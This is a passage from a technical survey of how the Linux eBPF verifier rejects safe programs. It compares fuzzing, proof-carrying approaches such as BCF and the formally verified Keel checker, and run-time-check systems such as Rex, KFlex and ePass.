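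The two studies also differ on how much program size matters. Splitting and simplifying programs is the most common workaround in the commit logs, but exceeding a limit is not among the twelve causes of program bugs that Zheng and colleagues found. Programs that people post in questions tend to be short, whereas Cilium's are among the largest in use. The compiler is a major cause in both studies, accounting for 41 per cent of the rejections of correct source in Zheng and colleagues' study and about 30 per cent of the workarounds in the commit logs.

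Neither study can show what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects. Both start from cases where something went wrong, so they omit safe programs that loaded at the first attempt, rejections that developers resolved without reporting them, and programs that developers never wrote because they expected trouble. Sun reports that proofs allowed 403 of 512 rejected programs to load, but this sample also contains only rejected programs.

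A survey of programs in everyday use would underestimate how often the verifier rejects safe programs. It would find almost no rejections, because developers have already reworked those programs until they passed. A useful estimate would need programs that people wrote without the verifier in mind, and an independent way to establish which of them are safe.

### Refusals that a fuzzer found

Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, built an independent way to check safety, although they applied it to random programs. Their tool, Veritas, is a fuzzer, which tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Earlier fuzzers for the verifier mostly ran the programs it accepted and watched for errors. This can reveal a false acceptance, but it can't show that a rejected program would have been safe, because rejected programs never run.

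Veritas compares the verifier's decision with an exact specification of what each instruction does and when it is safe. A solver determines whether the generated program meets these safety conditions. Because the solver works with exact values instead of the verifier's ranges, it preserves relations like the one in the stack-trace program. If the solver and the verifier disagree, one of them is wrong.

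Lyu and colleagues ran Veritas on and off for three months and found 15 bugs. Nine caused the verifier to reject safe programs, and three caused it to accept unsafe ones. One let programs use atomic instructions, which are meant for memory shared by several processors, on private memory, where they serve no purpose. The other two were ordinary programming errors in the verifier.

The researchers attribute four of the nine false rejections to imprecision that is part of the verifier's design. One of these had cost a developer of process schedulers hours of debugging. The program looked roughly like this:

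```c
uint32_t array[11];
uint32_t x = ctx_value;       /* could be any number */

if (x < 11) {
    res = compute_value();
    array[x] = res;           /* refused */
}
```

The test keeps `x` between 0 and 10. The compiler stores `x` on the stack, at an address divisible by 4 but not by 8. The program loads `x` into a register for the test, and the verifier narrows the register's range to 0 to 10. Computing `res` overwrites that register, so the program reloads `x` from the stack before writing to the array. The verifier copies a register's narrowed range to the matching stack slot only if the slot's address is divisible by 8. It therefore treats the reloaded `x` as an unknown number and rejects the write. C programmers don't normally choose where the compiler puts a variable on the stack, so a small change elsewhere in the function could make the problem appear or disappear.

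Another bug made the verifier reject a program that stores 1 and 2 in neighbouring four-byte entries of an array on the stack. The verifier rejected the second store with a message about corrupting a saved pointer. It assumed that the eight bytes containing both entries might hold a pointer, and did not check that the program had just stored a number there. The bug affected only programs without permission to leak kernel data, and the kernel developers have since fixed it.

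These examples show that the verifier can wrongly reject small, ordinary programs. Some of the programs that exposed bugs had only two instructions. Veritas generated small programs because the solver took about 10 seconds on average to check one with 5 to 30 instructions, and timed out after 15 minutes on 0.2 per cent of them. Lyu and colleagues do not suggest replacing the verifier with Veritas.

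The kernel's developers quickly fixed eight of the 15 bugs. The three they had not acknowledged all involved rejections of safe programs and came from the verifier's basic design. According to Lyu and colleagues, the developers give such problems a lower priority than security holes and new features. This makes sense for a kernel, since a false acceptance can give an attacker control of the machine, but as a result known false rejections can remain for years.

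Veritas's nine bugs are distinct kinds of mistake, so counting them gives little indication of how many programs each one affects. The stack-slot problem could affect thousands of programs, while another might affect hardly any. Veritas also cannot find rejections caused by the complexity limit, because its specification treats any run of more than a million instructions as unsafe, which turns a limit on the verifier's own work into a rule about the program.

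### What the limit cost BMC

The clearest example of how the complexity limit affects a real project is BMC, a cache that Ghigoff, Sopena and colleagues (2021) built inside the Linux kernel. It speeds up Memcached, a widely used program that keeps data in memory and lets other programs retrieve it by key. Much of the time Memcached takes to answer a request is spent in the kernel's network code. BMC examines each request before it reaches this code and replies immediately if it has a copy of the data. Otherwise, it passes the request on to Memcached.

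Jia and colleagues note that the design needs only two eBPF programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets, but the developers had to split them into seven. A blog post summarising the paper, also called *BMC* (2021), gives the size of each part and the number of instructions the verifier processed for it on Linux 5.3. The program that prepares the reply packet has 178 instructions, and the verifier processed 181. The program that hashes the keys has 142 instructions, but it loops over every byte of the keys, so the verifier processed about 788,000. That is almost four fifths of the limit, and three of the other programs also loop over packet contents.

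The seven programs are connected by tail calls, which jump from one eBPF program to another without returning. The verifier analyses each program separately at load time, so each has its own limit of one million processed instructions. But nothing the verifier established about the previous program's values carries over, so the new program has to check the packet's bounds again. It can receive intermediate results only through a map or similar storage. Jia and colleagues point out that passing data through maps adds runtime overhead and that splitting the program makes the code harder to maintain.

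Even after the split, the developers had to limit BMC to keys of at most 250 bytes and values of at most 1,000 bytes. They found these limits by trial and error. The key limit excludes no legitimate data, because Memcached itself does not accept longer keys. The value limit does exclude some, although about 95 per cent of the values in a study of Facebook's traffic were shorter than 1,000 bytes. Memcached still answers the requests that BMC can't handle, but more slowly.

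Despite these restrictions, BMC tripled Memcached's performance even when it could handle only a quarter of the requests. Its restriction to UDP comes from running before the kernel's network code, not from the verifier. Handling TCP's connections and acknowledgements there would be difficult.

A developer starting today would probably need fewer workarounds, since `bpf_loop` would spare the verifier from going through the keys byte by byte.

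### One program for many kernels

Yu traces how Linux came to accept several safe patterns that it once rejected. Each improvement to the verifier helps only on kernels that include it.

| Safe pattern | Refused before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a variable number of bytes, from 1 to 8, into an eight-byte buffer | Linux 4.11 | Helpers began to accept a length with a known range |
| Limiting a length with a 32-bit comparison | Linux 5.7 | The verifier began to track the lower half of each register separately |
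| Setting r9 to r6 + 8, then checking r6 to limit r9 | The change of 2024 | The verifier began to track constant differences between registers |

The second pattern occurs in ordinary C. A program declares a length as `int`, exits if it is below 0 or above 64, and then copies that many bytes. An `int` has 32 bits, so the compiler can compare just the lower half of the 64-bit register. Before Linux 5.7, the verifier kept ranges only for whole registers, so such a comparison did not narrow the range. The verifier treated the length as if it could be any 64-bit number and rejected the copy. If the programmer had declared the length as a 64-bit number, the same checks would have worked.

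Cilium runs on its users' machines, which have many different kernels, so its programs can use a pattern only if the verifier in every one of those kernels accepts it. A company that runs its own servers can instead choose one kernel version and write its programs for that.

Jia and colleagues describe a case in which the verifier mishandled constant offsets and rejected a correct access to the context. Kernel developers had already fixed the bug, but some of the kernel versions that Cilium supported lacked the fix. Cilium's developers rewrote the access so that it would pass on every supported version.

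## Proofs supplied with the program

The program that puts two stack traces in one buffer is safe because the offset and the length always add up to 800. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, can easily prove this, but solvers are far too large for the kernel. Proof-carrying code keeps the solver outside the kernel. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel only checks the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the idea in the 1990s, and its applications included the original BPF.

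Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel does not have to trust the supplier's honesty or skill, because a false proof must contain an invalid step, which a correct checker will reject.

*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed Exoverifier, a new verifier built on this principle. It relied on a description of eBPF in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check (Fink, *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, 2026). According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large, and the project ended.

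The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) needs much smaller proofs because it keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when a check fails. Hao Sun of ETH Zurich presented an early version in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024).

### What happens after a failed check

In November 2025, Sun posted BCF to the kernel's mailing list under the title *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. Applied to the stack-trace program, it works like this:

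1. At the second call to `bpf_get_stack`, the verifier calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600. Instead of rejecting the program, it starts a refinement.
2. It traces the offset and the length back to their origin, which is the result of the first call.
3. It goes forward again over the same instructions, but now records exact formulas instead of ranges. If s is the unknown result of the first call, the second write starts at byte s and may be 800 − s bytes long.
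4. It forms the condition "the program takes this path and the access is unsafe". Here that means 0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800.
5. The kernel saves the state of the analysis and returns the condition to the loading tool, which runs outside the kernel. The tool passes it to a solver called cvc5.
6. The solver finds that no value of s meets the condition and produces a refutation proof, which derives a contradiction from it step by step. The tool sends this proof to the kernel.
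7. The kernel checks that the proof refutes the condition it sent out and that every step follows the rules. The verifier then treats the access as safe and continues from where it stopped.

If the solver finds a value that meets the condition, or fails to reach an answer, the program remains rejected.

BCF can also prove that a path is impossible. In Sun's six-instruction example, the solver proves that the condition for reaching one branch can never hold, so the verifier stops exploring that branch.

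Another case comes from Calico, a networking system for container clusters. The program makes the same test twice:

```
   if w8 != 5 goto A
   ...
A: if w8 != 5 goto B
   ...                   /* only if w8 is 5 */
```

If the program jumps to A at the first test, w8 is not 5, so it must also jump to B at the second. But the verifier records only that w8 lies between 0 and 255, and it can't exclude 5 from that range. It therefore also follows the path on which w8 is 5 at the second test, finds an invalid memory access and rejects the program.

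The verifier could record the gap by splitting its state at the first test, but Sun points out that it would then have more states to explore after every such comparison. Vishwanathan and colleagues' test for contradictory states would not help, because the recorded range and bits do not contradict each other. With BCF, only programs that fail a check require extra work.

### The proof for the buffer program

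Cai and colleagues print the 33-step, 852-byte proof for the stack-trace program. If the second write starts at offset o and ends at byte t, then t = o + (800 − s), and the proof must show that t cannot exceed 800.

| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 800 < 800 is false, s + (800 + −s) = 800, and 800 − s = 800 + −s |
| 3 to 22 | o = s |
| 23 and 24 | t = s + (800 + −s), so t = 800 |
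| 25 to 29 | t > 800 is false |
| 30 and 31 | Assume the verifier's condition, which includes t > 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

The essential argument is in steps 1, 2, 23 and 24. Step 2 turns the subtraction into the addition of a negative number, and step 1 cancels s against −s. Steps 23 and 24 put these results into the formula for t.

Twenty of the proof's 33 steps deal with a conversion that a programmer would hardly notice. The helper returns a 32-bit number, but eBPF calculates addresses with 64 bits. The verifier's formula therefore extends s to 64 bits, adds it to the buffer's starting offset of 0, and takes the lower 32 bits of the sum. The 20 steps show that the result is still s.

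The equation holds for every 32-bit number, even where the arithmetic wraps around, so the proof needs only the second half of the condition, not the fact that s lies between 0 and 800.

Each proof step cites one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it relies on. Most of the rules are simple. For example, one derives A from "A and B", and another derives x = z from x = y and y = z. A few are more complex, such as those that simplify a sum or translate an operation on whole numbers into operations on single bits.

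A short program can need a long proof. The proof refuting the condition in Sun's six-instruction example has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, probably because the example's shift and `&` require reasoning about individual bits.

### Proofs made at compile time

Proof-Carrying BPF (Cai and Nagarakatte, 2026) produces the proofs before the program is loaded. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier to find the checks that will fail in the kernel, then obtains the refutation proofs from cvc5 and stores them in the program's file. BCF instead runs the solver during loading, while verification is paused.

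A machine that loads such a file doesn't need a solver, which suits a project like Cilium that distributes its programs to many users. But the compiler has to predict exactly which conditions the kernel will need proved. Each proof is valid for only one condition, though the names of the unknowns can differ. Verifiers in different kernels can also fail at different points, so a file might need several sets of proofs. A missing or unsuitable proof doesn't make loading less safe, but the program stays rejected.

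Neither system requires the programmer to write any part of the proof. In *VEP*, by contrast, Wu, Feng and colleagues have the programmer annotate the C source. A verifier outside the kernel checks the source against the annotations, and a special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode, where a small checker can use them. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, avoid most of this work by using a type system to infer the proof. Their tool, VeRefine, outperformed PREVAIL on most of their industrial benchmarks.

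### How many programs BCF recovered

With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, or 79 per cent. To find false rejections, Sun compiled programs from projects such as Calico, Cilium and Inspektor Gadget with different compiler versions and settings. This produced 1,588 rejected files, many of them variants of the same source. Sun counted two files as duplicates if the verifier processed the same number of instructions and states for both. Removing duplicates left 512.

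The set contains several builds of the same programs, so one difficulty can appear many times. The projects' developers had presumably already made the source pass with their usual compiler settings. The 79 per cent is therefore better evidence about false rejections that appear when the compiler changes than about false rejections of programs written from scratch.

In one of the recovered patterns, the program indexes a system call table with 501 one-byte entries. It copies the lower half of r8 into r1 and exits if r1 is greater than 499. Later it keeps only the lowest nine bits of r8 and uses them as the index. The index can't exceed 499, but the verifier doesn't carry the limit on r1 over to r8, so it calculates a maximum of 511 and rejects the access.

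Cai and colleagues write that BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF have together allowed thousands of programs that the verifier had rejected to load, but they don't give separate figures for the two. When they ran BCF themselves on the 1,588 files, without removing duplicates, it loaded 1,226, or 77 per cent.

The proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under three seconds. That is slow by the verifier's standards, but such proofs are rare. Cai and colleagues found that 98.6 per cent of the checks in the kernel took about 12 to 13 microseconds. Neither time includes the solver's running time, which also delays loading with BCF.

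### The kernel patches

Sun posted the 17 patches as a request for comments, the usual way to present a large change before proposing it for inclusion. They add about 2,100 lines and form the first of four sets. The second patch contains the proof checker's main loop but only placeholders for the rules, which Sun left to later sets.

Eight days later, Starovoitov sent a reply that began "This is not a review yet". Starovoitov asked why the collection contained about 1,500 files when Sun reported on 512, noted that many of the failures looked alike, and asked which gaps in the verifier the collection revealed beyond three that Sun had described. If a few gaps caused most of the false rejections, kernel developers could close them one at a time, as they did with registers that differ by a constant, and would have less need for a proof system.

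Sun answered with further examples, including the system-call table and the repeated test, and said that small improvements to the verifier would hardly solve some of them. Sun had not managed to sort all the failures because the verifier's error messages varied too much. A year later, Cai and colleagues added BCF's patches to a development version of Linux 6.19 for their own experiments.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

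BCF keeps the solver out of the kernel, but it adds a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. If the checker accepts a proof of a false claim, the verifier relies on that claim and may let an unsafe program load. Sun argued that the checker is much easier to get right than the verifier. The proof rules are independent of one another, so developers can examine them one by one, whereas a new field in the verifier's state affects how it handles every instruction and how it compares states for pruning.

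Cai and colleagues did so, and found 13 bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 | The checker reads an equation and assumes that it is true |
| Incorrect rules | 6 | A rule ignores the possibility that a product is too large for its register |
| Missing checks on a step's inputs | 4 | A rule meant for true-or-false statements also accepts numbers |
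| Memory errors | 2 | The checker writes past the end of an array |

The rule about products simplifies a comparison between two products that share a factor. It is correct in ordinary mathematics, but machine numbers have a fixed width, and a product that doesn't fit wraps around. For example, in signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is −128. The rule lacked a condition to exclude such cases, which Cai and colleagues noticed when they tried and failed to prove the rule correct.

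Ordinary testing could easily miss most of these bugs. Sun had run the checker on proofs from cvc5, but a checker that accepts a correct step without examining it still gives the right result. In the proofs for 361 of the program files, 7.2 per cent of the steps were of the kind the checker did not examine. One such step is among the twenty in the buffer proof that deal with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

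Cai and colleagues showed that the bugs let forged proofs pass BCF's checker in the kernel, which could allow unsafe programs to load. BCF is available only to privileged users, so an attacker would first need permission to load eBPF programs.

### Keel

Cai and colleagues fixed the problem by writing a new checker, Keel, which accepts the same proof format. They first wrote it as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that if the function accepts a refutation proof, no values can satisfy the condition.

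The kernel can't run Lean code, so they rewrote the checker in a small subset of C that they had described in Lean. They proved that this version accepts a proof only if the first version does. They also proved that it never reads or writes outside its memory, frees everything it allocates, and avoids operations the C standard leaves undefined. A short program then prints this version as about 6,600 lines of ordinary C.

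Even a correct checker could be dangerous if a small proof could make it run for hours. Keel therefore starts with a work budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the combined size of the proof and the condition. It subtracts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the proof if either runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that this keeps total time and memory within bounds that are linear in the input size. In their tests, no proof ran out of budget.

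The proof that the C version matches the first version takes 52,398 lines of Lean, about eight per line of C. The proof about time and memory takes another 12,863. The researchers designed the checker and chose the theorems, and used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs and much of the code. They also used the models to compare BCF's code with the specification. Since Lean checks every proof, the guarantees do not depend on the models' reasoning being correct.

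Adding rules to Keel takes little extra work. It keeps 164 algebraic rules in a table, separate from the code that applies them. The researchers added 13 more by writing a median of 35 lines of Lean per rule, without changing any of the C functions.

| Test | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,588 program files | Loads 1,226 | Loads the same 1,226 |
| 1,891 stored proofs | Accepts 1,522 | Accepts the same 1,522 and 16 more valid ones |
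| Forged proofs | Accepts them | Rejects them |
| Median time for the largest 1.4 per cent of proofs | 110 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Peak memory for the median proof | 10 kilobytes | 13 kilobytes |

Keel also processed 64 million altered proofs without crashing, hanging or leaking memory. Its speed comes mainly from storing each expression only once, so it can check whether two expressions are equal by comparing two numbers.

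The proofs about Keel don't cover everything that safety depends on. They show that nothing satisfies the condition Keel receives, but the verifier forms that condition and could get it wrong. If BCF's tracing code described an instruction incorrectly, a valid refutation could still let an unsafe program through. That code is substantial, since BCF's patches add or change about 1,400 lines of the verifier's main file. The guarantees also depend on the Lean descriptions of machine arithmetic, C and the kernel functions Keel calls, on the program that prints the C code, and on the compiler that translates it.

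### Limits and loops

BCF requests a proof when a safety check fails. A program that exceeds the complexity limit may not have failed any check, so there may be nothing for a proof to refute. Sun found the error "BPF program is too large" among the messages in the collection of rejected programs.

Proofs that a path is impossible help only a little with the complexity limit. Such a proof lets the verifier skip the rest of the path, but BCF requests it only after the verifier has followed the path to an apparent fault. BCF also stops the verifier from using some earlier states on that path for pruning, which can increase the work on other paths.

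A different kind of proof could reduce the verifier's work on loops. Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose supplying the kernel with loop invariants, which are statements that hold at the start of every iteration. For the loop that reads entry i + j of a ten-entry array while i rises from 0 and j falls from 9, a suitable invariant is i + j = 9. The checker would need to confirm three things:

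- The invariant holds at the start, since 0 + 9 = 9.
- One iteration preserves it, since (i + 1) + (j − 1) = i + j.
- It makes the access safe, since entry 9 exists.

Checking the invariant takes the same effort for ten iterations as for ten million, and the invariant keeps the relation between i and j that widening loses. Proving that the loop ends requires a separate argument, for example that i grows in each iteration and the loop stops when i reaches 10.

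The Munich prototype replaces the verifier's search instead of assisting it, and so far it handles only a subset of eBPF programs. In early experiments it did particularly well on larger programs for which the ordinary verifier has to explore many paths or repeat loops. It still needs a description of all the kernel's safety rules that the proof generator and the checker can share. This description must cover every helper function and program type, and it will need updating whenever the kernel changes. Sun outlines a similar extension of BCF, in which the loading tool would supply the possible states at the start of each loop and the kernel would confirm them in a single pass.

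A solver can also run out of time on a condition, because satisfiability is hard in general and multiplication makes the formulas much harder to solve. Even when a refutation exists, it may be too long to be useful.

In other cases the solver returns an answer, but the condition leaves out the fact that makes the program safe. Suppose a program reads an index from a map, and the software that fills the map only ever stores numbers below 10. The condition treats the index as an unknown number, so the solver correctly finds values for which the access would be out of bounds. No proof can rule out these values, because nothing in the bytecode limits the index. The programmer has to add a bounds check, even though it will never fail.

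## Replacing refusals with run-time checks and trusted functions

A bounds check for an index from a map adds an instruction or two to every run, but it lets the verifier accept the program. The kernel could use run-time checks far more often. When it can't prove some property of a program, it could load the program anyway and test the property while the program runs.

Run-time checks take time, and the software that inserts them or acts on them may contain bugs. If a check fails, the program also has to stop partway through, perhaps while holding a lock that the rest of the kernel needs.

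### Helper functions as an escape

eBPF programs have always had a way around the verifier, because they can call helper functions whose code it does not analyse. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, call helpers "escape hatches". They argue that the verifier's limits on expressiveness push work into unverified kernel code, so programmers put up with the restrictions without getting the promised safety.

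One study traced which other kernel functions each of the 249 eBPF helper functions in Linux 5.18 can call. `bpf_get_current_pid_tgid`, which returns the current process's ID, calls none. `bpf_sys_bpf`, which gives programs access to part of the `bpf()` system call, has a call graph of 4,845 functions. About half of the helpers call at least 30 other functions, and a third call at least 500. These are minimum figures, because the analysis ignored calls through function pointers. Kernel developers were adding about 50 helpers every two years.

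The researchers also searched the kernel's commit logs for security-related fixes from 2021 and 2022. They found 22 bugs in the verifier and 18 in helpers. In one experiment, they crashed the kernel with a program the verifier had accepted. The program passed `bpf_sys_bpf` a data structure containing a null pointer. The verifier did not look inside the structure, and the helper followed the pointer. In another experiment, nested calls to `bpf_loop` kept a program running for 800 seconds.

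This is good evidence that helpers are risky, but weaker evidence that the verifier's strictness is to blame. Most helpers give a program access to kernel data, which it would need in any language. The paper cites a count of 16 helpers (about 6 per cent of the 249) that a more expressive language would make unnecessary, including `bpf_loop` and functions that compare text or convert it to numbers. Jia and colleagues expect that safe Rust could also simplify many of the others.

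Developers who defend the verifier argue partly that only trusted administrators normally load programs. When a developer cited verifier vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2023 in support of extra memory protection, Starovoitov considered the proposal pointless. *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024) gives a technical defence. Kernel objects have rules that go beyond memory safety, and programs reach them only through defined interfaces, where automatic verification works well.

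### Rex: no verifier in the kernel

Rex loads programs into Linux without the verifier. Programmers write them in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out memory errors. The kernel doesn't analyse the compiled program, so safety depends on the Rust compiler, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is larger than the verifier. Safety also depends on a library that connects programs to the kernel's existing helpers and has about 3,500 lines, 360 of them in unsafe Rust.

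| Property | How Rex enforces it |
|---|---|
| Memory accesses stay in bounds | The compiler checks fixed sizes, and the program tests other accesses as it runs |
| The program releases its locks and references | The compiler inserts the release where the object's lifetime ends |
| The stack does not overflow | The compiler adds up stack use, or inserts tests if the program has recursive or indirect calls |
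| The program ends | A timer stops it |

Each processor core has a timer that fires at regular intervals, and its handler checks how long the program has been running. If the program has exceeded its time limit, the handler changes the saved address of the next instruction so that the processor continues in Rex's clean-up code. If the program is inside a helper, the handler only sets a flag, and the clean-up waits until the helper returns, because stopping a helper halfway could leave kernel data inconsistent.

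Rex sets both its timer interval and its time limit to the delay after which Linux reports a stalled processor, normally 21 seconds. A program that starts just after the timer fires is still slightly under the limit when it next fires, so the program can run for almost 42 seconds. The timed version of `may_goto` allows a quarter of a second.

The same clean-up code handles a panic, which is Rust's response to an error such as an out-of-bounds index. Rex records every lock and reference in a buffer when the program acquires it. After a panic, Rex releases everything in the buffer, restores the kernel's stack and returns a default error code. It then removes from the kernel the program, its maps and any other programs that share those maps, because the data in the maps may be half updated.

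To test Rex, Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, the Memcached cache that its developers had to split into seven eBPF programs. The Rex version has 326 lines of Rust, while the eBPF version has 513 lines of C. On eight cores, the Rex version answered 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version and 365,000 for Memcached alone. They attribute Rex's small lead partly to avoiding tail calls and the maps that carry data between them.

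Rex is slower in some smaller tests. An empty program took about 42 nanoseconds in both systems, but acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF, mainly because of the record-keeping. Looking up a value in a map took a few nanoseconds longer in Rex. In BMC, the run-time checks added less overhead than the workarounds they replaced. BMC is a favourable case, though, and a short program that already passes the verifier has no workarounds to remove.

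In 2023, LWN contrasted Rust programs, which panic when something goes wrong, with BPF programs, which are supposed to be free of such faults before they run. A reader, geofft (2023), replied in *Rust and static safety* that the Rust compiler also rules out many errors in advance.

A second version of Rex, developed at Google, moves further in that direction. Gattani (2026) writes in *Slaying the BPF Verifier* that the first version's run-time protection had considerable architectural and performance drawbacks. The new version excludes panics altogether. A special compiler pass checks much the same properties as the verifier, but programs can still use complex data structures and loops whose length depends on the data. Google has tried it with its ghOSt scheduler.

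This partly brings back the original problem, because a compiler that excludes every panic has to prove that each index is in bounds and reject code where it can't. Jia and colleagues had warned that automatic checks for panics would probably recreate the language-verifier gap. Compiler errors should at least be easier for programmers to understand, because they refer to the source rather than bytecode.

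### KFlex: proofs for the kernel's memory, checks for the program's own

KFlex, by Dwivedi and colleagues, reduces what the verifier has to prove by separating the kernel's resources, such as its memory and locks, from memory that belongs only to the program. The verifier still has to prove that the program uses the kernel's resources correctly, but KFlex relies on run-time checks for the program's own memory and for termination.

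A program declares a heap, a memory area of its own, and can build any data structure there. It can then search a linked list with an ordinary loop:

```c
while (node->next != NULL)
    node = node->next;
```

The ordinary verifier rejects this loop because it can't prove that the list ends. KFlex accepts the loop and adds instructions to the bytecode, some of which keep each memory access inside the heap. Systems of this kind commonly do this by overwriting the upper bits of the address. A bad pointer can then damage only the program's own data. Other instructions allow the kernel to stop the loop. KFlex omits many of these instructions where the verifier's analysis shows that an access is in bounds or a loop ends.

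When KFlex stops a program, it must release the kernel resources the program holds. Sahu notes in Linux Plumbers slides on stopping BPF programs that maintaining a list of live objects, as Rex does, takes time even in runs that finish normally. KFlex avoids most of this overhead because the verifier has already determined which resources the program holds at each point. To make this possible, KFlex restricts loops that acquire kernel resources, so that a program can't accumulate an unknown number of them.

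Dwivedi and colleagues used KFlex to handle both Memcached reads and writes inside the kernel. Their version was up to 2.83 times as fast as an eBPF-based one, which could handle only reads, and up to 3.01 times as fast as ordinary Memcached. For Redis, another data store, throughput rose by 65 per cent. Much of the Memcached gain over eBPF probably comes from moving more work into the kernel, so it doesn't measure the overhead of the checks.

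KFlex runs existing eBPF programs unchanged. However, it also keeps the verifier's false rejections wherever a program uses the kernel's resources.

### ePass: repair the program and verify it again

ePass changes the program and leaves the final decision to the verifier. Xiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ePass*, show the kind of program it repairs:

```c
int id = bpf_ktime_get_ns() % 10;
...
bpf_printk("%d", arr[id]);    /* arr has 10 entries */
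```

The remainder after division by 10 is always between 0 and 9, but the verifier rejected the array access. It also rejected a version with an explicit test that `id` was in range, presumably because the compiler deleted a test that could never fail. ePass works on the bytecode after the compiler has finished:

1. The verifier rejects the program, and a small addition to the kernel records the error and the relevant register ranges.
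2. ePass translates the bytecode into a form that is easier to edit.
3. A transformation for this type of error inserts a bounds check before the access.
4. ePass turns the result back into bytecode and submits it to the verifier again.

The cycle repeats until the program passes or ePass reaches a retry limit. In the first design, most of ePass's code ran inside the kernel. According to the ePass team's *Research Update* of June 2026, that code now runs outside, and only 112 lines remain in the kernel. Because the verifier checks every changed program, a mistake in ePass should lead to a refusal rather than an unsafe program. But the verifier would accept a safe repair that made the program do the wrong thing.

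Another transformation handles loops that exhaust the verifier's instruction budget. It adds a counter with a temporary limit to every loop and runs the verifier. It then removes the counters from loops that never reached the limit and divides the remaining budget among the others. The program now loads, but a run that reaches its limit ends early. In one test, ePass stopped an overlong program after about 20 milliseconds, while a watchdog timer had not stopped it after 50.

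The ePass team collected 23 safe programs that the verifier had rejected. ePass got 21 of them accepted, compared with 19 for the proof-based BCF and 2 for KFlex. The sample is small, and the team that built ePass chose it. KFlex's low figure is expected because its designers were trying to support new kinds of programs, not repair the verifier's reasoning about existing ones.

Xiang and colleagues measured the slowdown on Falco, a security monitor. Instruction counters added 0.2 to 2.6 per cent to the benchmark times, and checks for reads of uninitialised stack memory added 0.5 to 3.8 per cent. ePass does not yet support programs whose functions call one another, which excludes many large ones.

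### What should happen when a program divides by zero?

Suppose a program divides its byte count by its packet count, and the packet count is 0. On common Intel and AMD processors, an unprotected division would cause a fault in the kernel. There are several ways to prevent this.

| Approach | What happens | The program afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF's normal rule | The result is 0 and the run continues | Stays loaded |
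| ePass's guard | The run ends | Stays loaded |
| Rex's panic | The run ends and Rex releases kernel resources | Rex removes it |
| A verifier that requires a non-zero divisor | The program does not load | The author adds a test |

eBPF's rule is cheap, but it can hide a mistake. If the program treats a small average packet size as a sign of an attack, a false average of 0 could make it block harmless traffic.

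In ePass, a transformation that inserts a check before every division by a variable takes only 49 lines. If the divisor is 0, the program exits, and in Xiang and colleagues' example it returns 0. The effect of that value depends on where the program runs. At the network driver's hook, it makes the kernel drop the packet, but in a traffic classifier it lets the packet through.

Rex's more drastic response prevents a faulty program from continuing with inconsistent data, but a firewall that panics once stays unloaded until somebody loads it again. If an outsider could trigger the division with a specially made packet, that one packet would disable the firewall.

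With a refusal, the programmer learns about the problem before the program handles any traffic. The Linux verifier already rejects division by a constant 0. If it also required proof that every variable divisor is nonzero, it would reject programs whose divisor is never 0 whenever it couldn't prove that. All four approaches protect the kernel, so the choice between them depends on the program's purpose. A wrong decision in a firewall can matter more than a wrong sample in a profiler.

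### How many checks a program would need

Run-time checks are more attractive if a program needs only a few. Huang, Sampson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SoK* how many memory operations in existing programs an automatic analysis cannot prove safe. They applied two analysis methods developed for ordinary C programs to 31 programs from the Linux kernel and 126 from BCC, a popular collection of tracing tools.

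Between 1.62 and 3.74 per cent of the memory operations remained unproven, compared with 8.81 per cent in a set of C programs. The lower figure covers only operations that no information about the kernel would help to prove safe. The higher figure also includes those that remained unproven only because the analysis lacked such information, for example the size of a map. When the researchers supplied some of it from header files and map definitions, the higher figure fell to 1.74 per cent.

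At the original rate of 1.6 to 3.7 per cent, a program with 1,000 memory operations needs 16 to 37 checks. About 82 per cent of the operations not proven safe might go out of bounds, which a simple comparison can often prevent. Another 13 per cent might use memory before the kernel has allocated it or after the kernel has freed it. These are harder to check because the address alone does not show whether the object still exists.

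Huang and colleagues also report an average of 37 to 85 unproven operations per program. Combined with the percentages, this would mean that an average program has about 2,280 memory operations, which seems high for a collection of mostly small tracing tools. But even 85 checks would be acceptable in many programs. If each took a nanosecond and ran once, they would add 85 nanoseconds, about twice the time that an empty eBPF program took in the Rex tests. A check inside a loop could add far more time.

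The study used different analysis methods from the Linux verifier's, so it does not measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs. It also tested published programs, and programs written without the verifier in mind might need more checks. Still, the results support Huang and colleagues' recommendation to check selected operations rather than every memory access.

### Ordinary Rust in BPF

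Starovoitov wants BPF itself to fall back to run-time checks where the verifier now rejects programs. *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026) covers the ideas he presented at that year's Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory-Management, and BPF Summit, amid reports of coding agents giving up on eBPF. Under his plan, the kernel would run ordinary Rust programs, and the verifier would still prove memory safety but no longer termination.

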